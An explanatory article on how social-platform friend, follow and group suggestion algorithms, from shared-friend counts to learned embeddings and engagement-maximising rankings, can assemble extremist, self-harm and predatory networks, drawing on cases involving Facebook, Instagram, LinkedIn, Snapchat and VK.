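# How Friend, Follow and Group Suggestions Can Assemble Harmful Communities

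## What friend, follow and group suggestions are

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Snapchat regularly suggest people to befriend, accounts to follow and groups to join. These are link suggestions when the platform makes them without the user having searched for that person or group. Facebook calls its friend suggestions "People You May Know", Instagram has "Accounts You May Follow", and Snapchat has "Quick Add". These features reunite classmates and help people find work, but they have also connected extremists with each other and children with predatory adults. Largely the same methods produce both the helpful and the harmful suggestions.

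LinkedIn launched People You May Know in 2006. In June of that year it had just under 8 million accounts, but members were not seeking each other out at the rate executives had expected, according to Davenport and Patil's *Data Scientist*. Facebook adopted the idea and the name in May 2008, according to a 2018 history of the feature in Gizmodo. Twitter followed in July 2010 with "Suggestions for You", which it announced in a post called *Discovering Who To Follow*. Lars Backstrom, the engineer in charge of Facebook's version, described the business interest when he said "People with more friends use the site more" in a 2010 talk.

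By 2012, more than half of connections and more than half of group joins on LinkedIn came from recommendations, according to the company's conference slides, *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012). These figures do not measure what the suggestions added, because some members would have found the same colleague through search. The slides call this problem "cannibalization" and list it among the pitfalls of testing. When a suggested connection turns out to be harmful, it is just as hard to establish what would have happened without the suggestion.

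### Friends, follows and groups

A friend link is mutual, since one user sends a request and the other accepts it. Facebook shows friend suggestions as a row of profiles in the Feed, its main stream of posts. VK, a Russian social network, shows them in a sidebar, in a separate feed and when new users set up their accounts, according to Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026).

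A follow is one-way. The follower receives the account's posts, and the owner of a public account need not do anything in return. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in its public description *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* that follow suggestions appear under headings such as "Suggested for You" and "Discover People" and in the Explore tab. Instagram may also show a list of similar accounts just after a user follows someone.

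Joining a group puts the user in a shared space with all its members at once. For a group of 5,000 people, making those connections by friend request would take a very long time. According to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, Facebook suggests both public and private groups, mostly as users scroll through the Feed.

Platforms also recommend posts, which a user sees and then scrolls past, but accepting a friend, follow or group suggestion creates a link that stays until someone removes it. The link also changes what the user sees from then on. On Facebook, for example, the ordinary Feed consists of content from the people, Pages and groups that the user has connected with (Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* treats recommended content separately). In a two-week live test by VK's engineers, a better ranking model raised friend additions from suggestions by 16% and time spent in the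 content feed by 0.28%. Utushkin and colleagues attribute the increase in time to the extra content that new friends bring.

The link also lets friends message each other and see each other's friends-only posts. Facebook users can limit incoming friend requests to friends of friends, but each new friend they accept then allows all of that friend's friends to send them requests. So when a platform stops making a bad suggestion, it prevents further links, but users can still use the ones they have already accepted.

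### Points, lines and triangles

Network researchers draw each account as a point, or node, and each link as a line, or edge. They draw a friendship as a plain line and a follow as an arrow. They can also draw a group as a different kind of point, with a line to every member. Two patterns in how people form these links explain much of what suggestion systems do.

*Strong and Weak Ties* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) defines triadic closure as the increased likelihood that two people with a friend in common will become friends themselves. For example, someone's colleague and neighbour might meet at that person's birthday dinner and later start running together. Their friendship completes a triangle between the three people. LinkedIn's version, as quoted by Gizmodo, is "If Alice knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, then maybe Alice knows Carol".

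Easley and Kleinberg give several reasons why triangles close, meaning that two people with a friend in common become friends themselves. The common friend gives them an opportunity to meet and a basis for trust, and may feel some strain as long as the two remain strangers. On a platform, the suggestion provides the opportunity, but it is more doubtful that it provides the trust. Three mutual friends look like a reference for a suggested person, but they are little reason to trust that person if they also accepted him or her as a stranger because of a suggestion.

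The other regularity is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be in contact more often than dissimilar ones. New parents, for example, often talk mostly to other people with small children. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed decades of research in *Birds of a Feather* and found the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and even acquaintance. In one US survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing expected if people chose confidants at random.

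Preference only partly explains homophily. McPherson and colleagues separate baseline homophily, which results from who is available to meet, from any further tilt towards similar people within that pool. A nurse on an all-female ward will have mostly women as work friends whatever her preferences. Link suggestions change availability by affecting whom a user comes across. Homophily and triadic closure can also reinforce each other. In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model to find that triadic closure can greatly amplify a small preference for similar people, since the friends of similar friends tend to be similar too.

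### From all accounts to one accepted link

VK's friendship network has 194 million users, which makes almost 19 quadrillion possible pairs. No platform can evaluate every pair each time someone opens the app, so platforms choose suggestions in steps.

1. Candidate generation picks some hundreds or thousands of possible links out of all accounts. For friend suggestions on Facebook, the candidates include friends of friends and members of the user's groups, according to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*. Instagram adds popular accounts in the user's region and accounts related to topics the user has recently engaged with. For groups, Facebook starts from those that friends have joined and, again, from recent topics.
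2. Ranking gives each candidate a score and sorts the list. The score is usually an estimate of what the user will do, such as the chance of sending a friend request.
3. Display puts the top of the list on the screen, after the platform has applied its filters. Facebook removes profiles that may break its Community Standards. With groups it filters before scoring, and also drops those with few members or in the wrong language or location.
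4. Acceptance is the users' part. They send a request, follow, join, dismiss the suggestion or ignore it, and a friend request still needs the other person's agreement.

How users respond to suggestions affects what the system suggests next. VK's engineers train the ranking model on these responses, counting a suggestion as a success if it leads to a new friendship and as a failure if the user ignores or hides it. A new friendship also becomes part of the network from which the system draws later candidates. Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) call this the recommendation cycle in *Link recommendations*. They simulated five suggestion methods and found that all of them tended to close triangles, meaning they linked people who already had a connection in common.

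The filters Meta describes mostly assess each profile or group on its own. They catch a group whose name and posts advertise stolen goods, but miss pairs of profiles that look ordinary separately and should never be suggested to each other, such as a child's and that of an adult who habitually contacts children. A platform needs an eligibility rule to bar such pairs from suggestions, however high they score in the ranking.

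### What people gain from suggestions

Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from LinkedIn. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments on People You May Know that randomly varied the share of weak ties (acquaintances rather than close friends) in the networks of over 20 million people. Over five years, those people formed 2 billion new ties and took 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties helped people move jobs, though the benefit did not rise steadily as ties got weaker. MIT News explains that acquaintances move in circles that overlap less with one's own, so they may pass on information that close friends lack.

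Because the variation was random, the result cannot simply reflect that people with many acquaintances were already better at finding work. It also supports the more general point that changing whom a platform suggests can alter people's lives offline, and there is no reason to think it can do so only for the better.

Isolated people may have the most to gain from suggestions. Someone with a rare illness, or a gay teenager in a small town, may have no friend who knows anybody in the same position, so suggestions based on shared friends do little for them. Suggestions based on topics can do more, for example by showing a patients' group to someone who has been reading about a diagnosis and didn't know such a group existed. Instagram leaves room for this kind of suggestion. It doesn't recommend accounts that discuss or depict suicide or self-harm in their name, photo or bio, but it makes an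 exception for accounts that focus on support, awareness and recovery.

The evidence for this benefit is more indirect than LinkedIn's. Easley and Kleinberg cite Bearman and Moody's finding that teenage girls whose friends mostly did not know each other were significantly more likely to contemplate suicide than girls with close-knit friends. This is a correlation, and distress may be a cause of loose friendships as well as a result. Still, it gives some reason to value introductions between friends of friends.

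### Harmful communities

A harmful community is a set of connected accounts whose connection enables serious harm, either among its members or to people they reach. Two accounts are enough if one belongs to an adult who uses the connection to abuse the child who holds the other. A thousand people who share a violent fantasy but have never been in contact are not a harmful community in this sense, and neither is a group that outsiders merely find distasteful.

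Some of these communities are made up of like-minded people who reinforce each other, such as extremist movements or networks whose members encourage one another to self-harm. Homophily and triadic closure both help these communities grow. Members may welcome every new connection, so the platform will receive few of the dismissals and complaints that usually correct poor suggestions.

An illegal market works differently because it has two sides. A seller of stolen card details doesn't have to resemble the buyers, and the buyers don't have to know each other. But buyers tend to look at the same sort of content and join the same groups, and a system that learns from behaviour can use that pattern to send the next buyer to the same place. Much of the harm falls on people outside the market, such as the card owners, although a fraudulent seller may also cheat the buyers.

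When an offender seeks out a target, only the offender wants the connection for its real purpose. The main case is adults who prey on children. The adult and the child differ in age and often in everything else, but they can still come to have friends in common. Once one pupil accepts a stranger's request, the stranger shares a friend with every classmate connected to that pupil, and a system that counts shared friends may then suggest those classmates to the stranger. If they accept the stranger's requests, the ranking model records each acceptance as a success.

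All of this can happen without anyone designing the suggestions to build such communities. The same code that introduces members of a book club to each other because they share friends and interests will do so for members of a fraud ring. But a company may know of the effect and leave it in place. People at Facebook understood early that some accurate guesses were unwelcome. A person familiar with the early work on People You May Know told Gizmodo of a golden rule, "Don't suggest the mistress to the wife". In 2016 the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth argued in an internal memo that anything that connects more people more often is "*de facto* good", and that this justified the company's "questionable contact importing practices". One executive's memo is not company policy, but Bosworth was clearly aware of some of the drawbacks.

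Documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that Facebook's researchers knew and worried that group recommendations could radicalise users, according to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021). Facebook answered that it had since made many changes to curtail group recommendations and had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, which monitored what a panel of users saw, found that Facebook had continued to suggest political groups.

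## Suggestions based on shared friends and uploaded contacts

The simplest methods for suggesting people use only the record of who is linked to whom. They ignore what people post and why they know each other.

### Counting shared friends

A user called Nina has 200 friends. To find people to suggest to her, the system lists the friends of each of her friends. If they have 200 friends each, the list has 40,000 entries, but many people appear on it several times. The system removes Nina and her existing friends, then counts how often each remaining person appears. This is the number of friends the person shares with Nina, which researchers call the common-neighbour count. The system ranks the people with the highest counts first.

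The computer scientists David Liben-Nowell and Jon Kleinberg defined the general task as link prediction, which means using a snapshot of a network to predict which links will appear in it by a later date. They compared many scores on networks of physicists, in which a link meant two people had written a paper together. Simple scores that used only shared neighbours did well compared with much more elaborate ones.

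The common-neighbour count has an obvious weakness, which is that every shared friend counts the same. Two people who both know a local politician with 5,000 friends may have nothing else in common. If they both know someone who has only eight friends, they probably belong to the same family or circle. The Adamic-Adar score, named after the researchers Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, therefore gives more weight to shared friends who have few links:

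score(x, y) = the sum, over every friend z that x and y share, of 1 / ln(number of links z has)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A shared friend with 10 links adds 0.43 to the score, and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14.

### When a newcomer meets a closed cluster

Suppose twelve accounts are all linked to each other and to nobody else, so each has 11 links. A new user, Ida, sends one of them a friend request and he accepts. He now has 12 links, so he adds 1/ln 12, or 0.40, to the score between Ida and each of the other eleven accounts. An ordinary friend with 500 links would add only 0.16.

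A stranger shares five of Ida's ordinary friends. His score is 0.80, so at first he ranks well above the members of the cluster. The table shows how this changes as Ida befriends more cluster members.

| Ida's links into the cluster | Friends she shares with each remaining member | Adamic-Adar score of each remaining member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.41 |

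When Ida has befriended two members, the others score the same as the stranger. When she has befriended three, the nine remaining members all rank clearly above him at once, so they may fill her whole row of suggestions. If the system used the plain common-neighbour count, the stranger would rank higher until Ida had befriended more than five members. The score is also the same in both directions, so Ida rises in the members' suggestions as they rise in hers.

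The result depends on the cluster being closed. If each member had another 488 friends outside it, each would have 500 links after accepting Ida and would add only 0.16 to the remaining members' scores. Three acceptances would give those members a score of 0.48, well below the stranger's. Few people have only eleven friends, all of whom know each other. But someone who opens a second account for an interest they hide from family and colleagues may come close, and members of harmful communities have good reasons to open such accounts.

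Facebook's actual ranking is more complicated than either score, but parts of it seem to work in the same direction. In his 2010 talk, Lars Backstrom explained that Facebook looked at how recently the shared friendships had formed as well as how many there were. According to Gizmodo, many new friendships among the same people suggested that a group had just formed offline. A cluster growing quickly online would produce much the same pattern. More recently, Meta has listed the ratio of mutual friends to total friends among the signals for users in the United States. Meta doesn't give the formula, but any such ratio will tend to rank accounts with few friends higher. Ida's three shared friends are 27% of a cluster member's original 11 friends, while five shared friends are 1% of a stranger's 500.

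### Random walks and Twitter's "Who to Follow"

Counting shared friends finds only people two steps away from the user, but a random walk can find people further away. The program starts at the user's account and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link from one account to the next, occasionally jumping back to the start. After many moves, the accounts it has visited most often are those with many short routes to the user.

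Twitter's "Who to Follow" service, which Gupta, Goel and colleagues described in *WTF*, worked this way and created millions of connections a day. Twitter's engineers kept the entire network of follows in the memory of a single server, which made the system simple enough to build and launch within a few months.

The system first uses random walks to pick a set of accounts close to the user, which the engineers called the circle of trust. It then lists the circle in a left column and all the accounts that the circle follows in a right column. Each account on the left divides its score equally among the accounts it follows, and each account on the right divides the score it receives among its followers in the circle. After several rounds, the accounts that the circle follows most have the highest scores on the right, and the system suggests those that the user doesn't already follow. As with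 Adamic-Adar, an account that follows few others gives more weight to each of them.

A closed cluster has an even stronger effect here. If a new user follows only three accounts, and those accounts follow only other members of their cluster, every walk stays inside the cluster until it jumps back to the start. The user's circle of trust, and the suggestions drawn from it, then consist entirely of members. In practice, most users, including most extremists, also follow some celebrities or news outlets, so walks can leave the cluster.

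The "circle of trust" can also include accounts the user doesn't trust. A user may follow an account out of curiosity or to argue with it, and the walk treats that follow like any other.

### Uploaded address books

All of these methods need an existing link to start from. In 2010 Backstrom considered it nearly impossible to suggest people beyond friends of friends, but he also showed a graph in which a good number of Facebook friendships had formed between people with no chain of friends connecting them. Gizmodo points out that Facebook would need other data to predict those friendships. Much of that data came from address books.

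When a user lets the app read the contacts on their phone, Facebook can match the numbers and email addresses to accounts. If Ben's number is in Ana's phone, the system can suggest Ben to Ana, and Ana to Ben, even if Ben has never uploaded anything. Meta says that one of the signals for People You May Know is whether the suggested person uploaded the user's contact details. According to Gizmodo, Facebook also attaches details from other people's address books to a user's account, where the user can't see or delete them. Facebook may therefore have a work email address that the user never provided.

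An entry in an address book does not necessarily indicate friendship, because anyone can save anyone's number, and people keep numbers for plumbers, landlords and former partners. Users also did not always know that they had supplied this information. Within a year of the launch of People You May Know, some were alarmed to see it suggest people they had emailed years before. Facebook had kept the addresses from a tool that helped new users find their contacts. According to Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Facebook began to disclose this only after the Commissioner investigated in 2012.

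Address books can also connect strangers. If two people both have a third person's number, a system can treat that person as a shared friend. This is reasonable if the third person is a football coach, but not if she is a divorce lawyer. Facebook's engineers at first avoided suggestions that relied solely on these "two hops" through a contact book, because they could easily break the engineers' golden rule against suggesting a mistress to a wife.

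Facebook may later have dropped this restriction. In 2017 it suggested Rebecca Porter to Kashmir Hill, a journalist who has investigated the feature. Porter was a great-aunt from an estranged part of Hill's family, and none of the relatives who connected them used Facebook. Hill's explanation, which Facebook has not confirmed, is that Porter and Hill's stepmother both had contact details for another member of the Porter family.

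The security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2016) argued in *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* that someone could easily misuse the suggestions to uncover sensitive information about others, because the feature apparently drew on phone numbers from users' devices as well as on friendships.

### Patients, sex workers and victims of abuse

In the summer of 2015, a psychiatrist in a fairly small town noticed that Facebook had begun suggesting her patients as friends. She rarely used the site and had not befriended any of them. Then one patient, a snowboarder in his thirties, showed her his own suggestions. They were usually people his age who shared his hobbies, but now they included a 70-year-old man with a walker and someone with cerebral palsy. He guessed that they were her patients too, and she recognised some of them. Another patient came across the full name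 and profile of someone she knew only from the office elevator.

*Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (Hill, Splinter, 2016) is about a psychiatrist Hill calls Lisa. Her patients included people with HIV, people who had attempted suicide and women in violent relationships. Lisa didn't think she had shared her contacts, but discovered that she had at some point given Facebook her mobile number. Hill guessed that many patients had the number in their phones and that Facebook used it to connect them with each other.

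This fits what Facebook says about contacts, but other explanations are possible. In a small town, some patients may have had friends in common. Lisa suspected that Facebook had used the location of their phones. Hill had interviewed a father with a similar suspicion after he attended a gathering for suicidal teenagers, a case that Sophos News (2016) also covered. Facebook told Hill that it had tested location for friend suggestions only briefly, and only at the city level. The company would not confirm or deny that the phone number was the source of the patients' suggestions, according to Fortune (2016). It said it could not explain the suggestions without more information from the people involved.

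Hill's 2017 Gizmodo article *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* describes a more dangerous form of the problem. A sex worker identified as Leila kept her work off Facebook and used a separate name, email address and phone number for it. She still saw regular clients in People You May Know on her ordinary account, and feared that Facebook was showing them her real name. Other sex workers in private support groups told her the same had happened to them. Ela Darling, a pornographic performer, had an account under her legal name that Facebook suggested to her fans. Some harassed her and tried to track down her family, and she deleted the account.

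Facebook told Hill that People You May Know used more than 100 signals, but not information from other companies' apps or phone location services. The company never explained how it had connected Leila with her clients. Clients may have had both of her numbers, or one of them may have saved her real email address. Neither Leila nor Hill could find out without the company's records.

Some victims have also reported that Facebook suggested their abusers to them as friends. In 2015 Kevin Kantor described in a spoken poem how Facebook had suggested his rapist, with whom he had three mutual friends. An essay in The Daily Dot explains that this is likely to happen to others because 70% of survivors know their attacker, and people who know each other often have friends in common. A high number of mutual friends doesn't show whether two people are former schoolmates or former partners with a restraining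 order between them.

A platform can also suggest the victim to the abuser first. A woman whom Gizmodo calls Flora went on one date in 2015 with a man who knew only her nickname. He then harassed her by text for months, and in 2016 he wrote that he now knew her real name because Facebook had suggested her to him. The suggestion could harm Flora without her accepting anything.

These individual accounts don't show how common such suggestions are. Facebook also makes so many suggestions that some striking ones will come up by chance. Hill reported in Gizmodo that she recorded more than 1,400 different people suggested to her over one summer, about 160 on a typical day, and that she knew only about 15% of them. But chance is a poor explanation when a whole group of patients appears in one patient's suggestions.

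Hill also asked why users could not turn the feature off. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, "An opt out is not something we think people would find useful." The company first advised users to refuse all friend requests, then admitted that most people did not have that setting and that it would not have helped. After the article on sex workers appeared, Facebook said, "We fell short here, and we will do better."

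Facebook let users limit friend requests to friends of friends, but still suggested those users to people outside that circle, who could not send them a request. According to Gizmodo, a Facebook spokesperson agreed with Hill that this was odd and said it would change. Meta now says that under this setting, only friends of friends see the user in People You May Know. This may help someone like Leila, but it would not have helped Kantor, whose attacker was already a friend of his friends.

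### The study of ISIS supporters on Facebook

Unlike the people in these cases, who wanted to stay apart, supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) often wanted to find each other. Waters and Postings (2018) mapped part of the supporters' Facebook network between October 2017 and March 2018. Their report, *Spiders of the Caliphate*, identified 1,000 supporters with ties to 96 countries and found 5,347 links between them. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that campaigns against extremist groups, funded and published the work.

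The researchers searched Facebook for recent ISIS propaganda with approving captions, looked at pages that supported the group, and checked who had liked or shared such posts. They also looked through part of the friends lists of the accounts they found. They counted people as supporters only if they had done something fairly explicit, such as posting propaganda with praise or repeatedly liking it. They left out hundreds of supporters whose location they could not establish.

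The resulting network looks a little like the closed cluster in the example above. On average, each supporter was linked to 10.7 others on the map. Only about 1% of all possible pairs were friends, but the average clustering coefficient, which measures how often two friends of the same person are also friends, was 0.24, compared with 1 in a fully closed cluster. After the researchers removed supporters with only one link, the coefficient for North America was 0.63.

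Friend-of-friend suggestions would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary acquaintance. Waters and Postings found that a network's strength depended mainly on geography, so many of these people may have known each other offline or met in local groups. The friends lists do not show how any friendship began. Because the researchers used some of those lists to find more supporters, their sample may also be more tightly connected than supporters as a whole.

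The direct evidence about suggestions comes from the researchers' own accounts. Gregory Waters befriended one ISIS supporter and then received dozens of others as suggested friends. Robert Postings liked several ordinary news pages about the Philippines and Marawi, a city there that ISIS fighters had captured. Facebook then suggested supporters and fighters based in the Philippines, although he had not befriended any supporters. Facebook also suggested supporters to two other profiles the researchers used. One had befriended three supporters, and the other had only viewed supporters' profiles.

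Shared friends can easily explain Waters's experience. If the supporter he befriended was friends with dozens of others, they all became his friends of friends at once. The suggested profiles that shared no friend with him need another explanation, such as their interest in certain pages or the profiles they had viewed. Embeddings, which are learned descriptions of behaviour, can produce such matches.

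The researchers also followed a non-Muslim man in New York who accepted a friend request from an Indonesian ISIS supporter in March 2017. At first the man wrote that he had no real religion but found Islam very interesting. By September he was liking openly pro-ISIS images that the Indonesian posted on his page, and he later befriended dozens of supporters, including active fighters in the Philippines. Waters and Postings think the Indonesian probably found him through a suggestion. Even if they are right about how the man's views changed, they could not see which suggestions the Indonesian was shown, and the Indonesian might have found him through a comment or a search.

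Newspapers overstated the findings. The Telegraph's *Facebook accused of introducing extremists to one another through 'suggested friends' feature* claimed that Facebook had helped introduce "thousands" of ISIS extremists to each other. The study mapped 1,000 people and did not count how many had met through a suggestion. It does support the claim that Facebook suggested known types of ISIS accounts, some of them belonging to active fighters, to people who had shown only slight interest.

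Facebook's response focused on removing content. A spokesman said there was "no place" for extremists on Facebook and that its automated systems found 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content it removed, according to The National's *Facebook 'suggested friends' connects ISIS extremists*. He also said there was "no easy technical fix". The company did not respond when David Gilbert of VICE News asked about the study. Waters told Gilbert that Facebook had by then removed 537 of the 1,000 accounts, up from 430 in early March.

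The 99% figure only covers content that Facebook removed, so it can't show how much was left. Brian Fishman, who managed the company's counterterrorism policy, had said in a 2017 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that removal numbers were not necessarily meaningful because "you don't know the denominator".

Fishman also said that Facebook's algorithms looked for accounts that were friends with many others disabled for terrorism, and passed them on for possible removal. The company was therefore using the friendship network to find extremists while using the same network to suggest friends to them. It could have stopped suggesting an account as soon as its friendships raised suspicion, before anyone decided whether to remove it. Such a rule would also catch some innocent people, including researchers like Waters, but being left out of other people's suggestions is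 a much smaller penalty than losing an account.

### The self-harm network on Instagram

Waters and Postings noticed the suggestions while studying something else, but the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar ("digital responsibility") set out to test Instagram more deliberately. Digitalt Ansvar (2024) created ten private profiles, five of them for users under 18, which followed and interacted with each other. In four rounds, a week apart, the researchers used the profiles to share 85 increasingly explicit posts about self-harm and to leave encouraging comments on each other's posts. They made all the images and videos themselves with practical effects, and kept the profiles private so that no real users would see the posts.

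Instagram did not remove any of the posts, restrict any of the profiles or point their owners to help. To check whether automatic detection was possible, the researchers ran the 81 images through an existing image classifier. It flagged 31 (38%), including 14 of the 16 most explicit. They concluded that Instagram could have detected much of the material and had chosen not to. The first part follows from the test, but the second is harder to establish because the researchers did not report how often the classifier would flag harmless images. On a platform of Instagram's size, even a low rate of false alarms would affect many people.

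To test the suggestions, the researchers created two new profiles registered as 13-year-olds. At first, Instagram suggested sports stars and influencers. After each new profile followed one member of the self-harm network, Instagram suggested the remaining members to both. With ten profiles in the network, that would be nine suggestions for each new profile.

The common-neighbour method would give this result whatever the ten profiles had posted. If they all followed each other, the one that a 13-year-old followed would have ten links, counting the child's. Each of the other nine would then score 0.43 on Adamic-Adar, and the child would have no friends elsewhere to generate competing suggestions. Ten private profiles about knitting might well have led to the same suggestions. Digitalt Ansvar's test shows that the content of this network did not stop Instagram from suggesting it to children,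 but without such a comparison group, it doesn't show that Instagram favours self-harm networks.

Instagram's rule against recommending accounts that depict self-harm in their name, photo or bio might not have caught these profiles, because the material was in their posts. A filter would need to consider an account's posts as well. That may be difficult for accounts that only hint at self-harm, but here some of the comments contained the Danish word for it.

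Earlier in 2024, one of Meta's policy chiefs had said that the company was much better at removing harmful content than it had been three to five years before. Meta also claimed to find 99.7% of the self-harm content it acted on before any user reported it. That percentage leaves out posts that neither Meta nor any user flags, and in a network of private profiles whose members all approve of the posts, there may be nobody who would report them. The figure also doesn't measure whom Instagram suggests. Digitalt Ansvar argued that EU law required Meta to change the suggestions, and announced that it would file a complaint with the Danish regulator.

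### What new test accounts can and cannot show

If Instagram suggests self-harm profiles even once to a test account set up as a 13-year-old's, no eligibility rule reliably prevents such suggestions. Two test accounts are enough to show this, but far too few to estimate how often it happens to real children.

Tests with new accounts will usually overstate the risk for people who have used a platform for years. A user with 300 friends will share ten or more ordinary friends with many candidates. Ten such friends add 1.61 to a candidate's Adamic-Adar score, and the user would need four links into the closed cluster from the earlier example before its remaining members scored as high. Meta also says that Facebook makes separate predictions for people who have fewer than 60 friends and do not use it daily. A researcher's new profile will often fall into that category, at least at first.

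Some real users do resemble a test account, however. A child who has just joined Instagram has few connections, and so does an extremist who opens a new account after a suspension, so their first few connections strongly affect whom the system suggests. But a real 13-year-old would probably add classmates on the first day and might upload a phone's contacts, and both would give the system other people to suggest.

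How researchers create their accounts may also affect the result. If one team sets up all the profiles on the same phones or the same internet connection, the platform might connect them for that reason. Facebook says it does not use location from phones or internet addresses for friend suggestions, but outsiders can't easily check this. A second network of accounts, set up in exactly the same way but with harmless posts, would help separate these effects from the effect of the content.

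Test accounts can't show how people respond to the suggestions either. Researchers decide in advance which profiles their accounts will follow, but a real child might ignore all nine suggestions, or might already know the other members from a group chat and find them without help. To measure how many links the suggestions add, a platform would have to withhold them from a random group of users and compare that group with users who still see them. The platform already has most of the data because it records which suggestions users accept.

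## Suggestions learned from behaviour, and what the ranking maximises

Facebook suggested ISIS supporters to Robert Postings although he had not befriended any, so shared friends cannot explain the suggestions. Nobody outside Facebook knows what produced them, but systems that learn from behaviour can make such a match because they compare what accounts do as well as who they are linked to.

### Accounts as lists of numbers

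These systems give each account an embedding, a list of numbers learned so that accounts with similar behaviour get similar lists. Meta (2019) described ig2vec, the method Instagram uses to learn these embeddings for its Explore tab. It is based on word2vec, which learns to represent a word from the words that tend to appear near it. Ig2vec treats the accounts a person interacts with as the words of a sentence. If many people like a post by one restorer of vintage tractors and then a post by another, the two restorers get similar lists, even if they have never heard of each other.

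Suppose each list had only two numbers. The restorers have (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a cat breeder has (0.1, 0.9). To compare two accounts, the system can multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers and add the results. The restorers score 0.74 with each other, while the first restorer scores only 0.18 with the breeder. Real embeddings are much longer. VK, for example, compares lists of 128 numbers.

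The system then uses nearest-neighbour search to find the accounts whose lists are closest to a given account's. In Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020), the search begins from a "seed", an account or post in which the user has shown explicit interest, and returns similar accounts or posts. Checking every account would take too long, so platforms organise the embeddings in advance and use an approximate search, which doesn't have to scan the entire set (Meta, 2023) but may miss a few close matches.

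An embedding search can find candidates any number of steps away from the user, according to *Robust Training Objectives Improve Embedding-based Retrieval in Industrial Recommendation Systems* (2024), which studied a friend recommendation system. This helps the two tractor restorers find each other, and it could equally help two fraudsters in different countries who have no friend in common.

### Learning from an account's neighbours

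A graph neural network builds an account's embedding, which is a list of numbers, partly from its neighbours' embeddings. It starts with a list for every account, then updates each one by mixing in a weighted average of the neighbours' lists, with more weight on the neighbours most useful for prediction. After a second round, each list also contains information about friends of friends. VK's network does two rounds and samples up to 30 friends at each step, so it may use up to 900 friends of friends to describe one person.

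Utushkin and colleagues at VK also measured how much the profile matters. Given one suggestion that a user accepted and one that the same user did not, their full model ranks the accepted one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version using only gender, age and number of friends was right 52% of the time, and one that learned only from the accounts' identities and links was right 60% of the time. An empty or false profile therefore does little to prevent a good match.

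Snapchat uses this approach to suggest friends. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of about 900 million users and 16.8 billion links, with 249 facts recorded about each user. Snapchat used to find candidates mainly by following links, for example to friends of friends, but searching these embeddings has since become its largest source of candidates.

Snapchat's engineers first trained the model on the friendship network, and later trained it on an "engagement graph" that links only users who have recently interacted. The change improved three of the company's measures by 5.8% to 10.8%. It also weakens the protection that having many ordinary friends gives against a closed cluster. Someone who messages five fellow extremists daily but never messages their 300 school friends is linked only to the five extremists in such a graph.

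In the other change, Snapchat began searching from the embeddings of a user's friends instead of the user's own, because the original method produced too narrow a range of candidates. A user who adds one member of a harmful community as a friend may get suggestions for people who resemble that member, even if the user's own behaviour has hardly changed.

Embeddings can also be unreliable for people with few links. *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that two quite different LinkedIn members could have very similar embeddings because each had a small network of a similar shape, which made it hard to group inactive members by their position in the network. The same may happen to new accounts, which also have few links.

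### What the ranking adds up

The search produces candidates, and the ranking decides which of them the user sees. A typical ranking objective is:

value of the list = the sum, over every account shown, of (chance that the suggestion is accepted × expected later interaction if it is)

For a friend suggestion, the first term combines the chance that the user sends a request with the chance that the other person accepts it. The second term represents what the platform wants the link to produce, such as messages, profile visits or time in the app.

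LinkedIn has published its version. For a member who might be shown another member, the score is:

score = pInvite × [1 + pAccept × (α + β × vEdge)]

Here pInvite is the chance that the first member sends an invitation, and pAccept is the chance that the second accepts it. vEdge is the value of the resulting link, and is higher for links likely to make the recipient more active on the site. Because of the 1 inside the brackets, an invitation adds to the score even if the recipient ignores it. Acceptance adds α, and the expected activity adds a further amount. Acharya and colleagues report experiments with α set to 1.0 and β to 2.8.

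Meta doesn't publish its ranking formula, but it lists some of the things it predicts. For People You May Know, these include the chance that a user will send a request and then send more from the same row of suggestions. An adult who sends requests to one child after another from that row would count as a success on this measure. On Instagram, Meta predicts whether the user will follow a suggested account, whether the account will follow back, and whether the user will visit its profile afterwards.

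The training data come from logs of what users did with earlier suggestions. VK used 1.4 billion records covering three years. If the model gives a suggestion a 90% chance of success and the user accepts it, the training error is 0.11 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9). If the user ignores it, the error is 2.30. The error is calculated the same way whether the suggestion would reunite two cousins or introduce a buyer to a seller of stolen cards.

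A company usually tests a new version on some users before launching it and compares them with others who still have the old one. VK reported more friend additions, 11.5% more people adding a suggested friend, more time in the feed and no slowdown. Snapchat's measures include new friends made and how many of those friends communicate in both directions. LinkedIn counted accepted invitations, sessions and active users. None of the three papers reports whether the new links led to more harassment or fraud, though the companies may check this internally. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar pattern across the industry, where methods are judged by gains in revenue, engagement or efficiency.

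### How a harmful pair comes out on top

A rare, strong interest can be a very good predictor of whether someone will accept a connection request. Millions of people like football, and most would ignore a request from a random fan. Someone who collects a rare kind of tractor part, or buys stolen card details, has far fewer people to choose from and more reason to accept. They are also likely to have plenty to discuss afterwards. The ranking objective rewards matches between collectors and matches between card buyers alike, because it has no term for how people use the connection.

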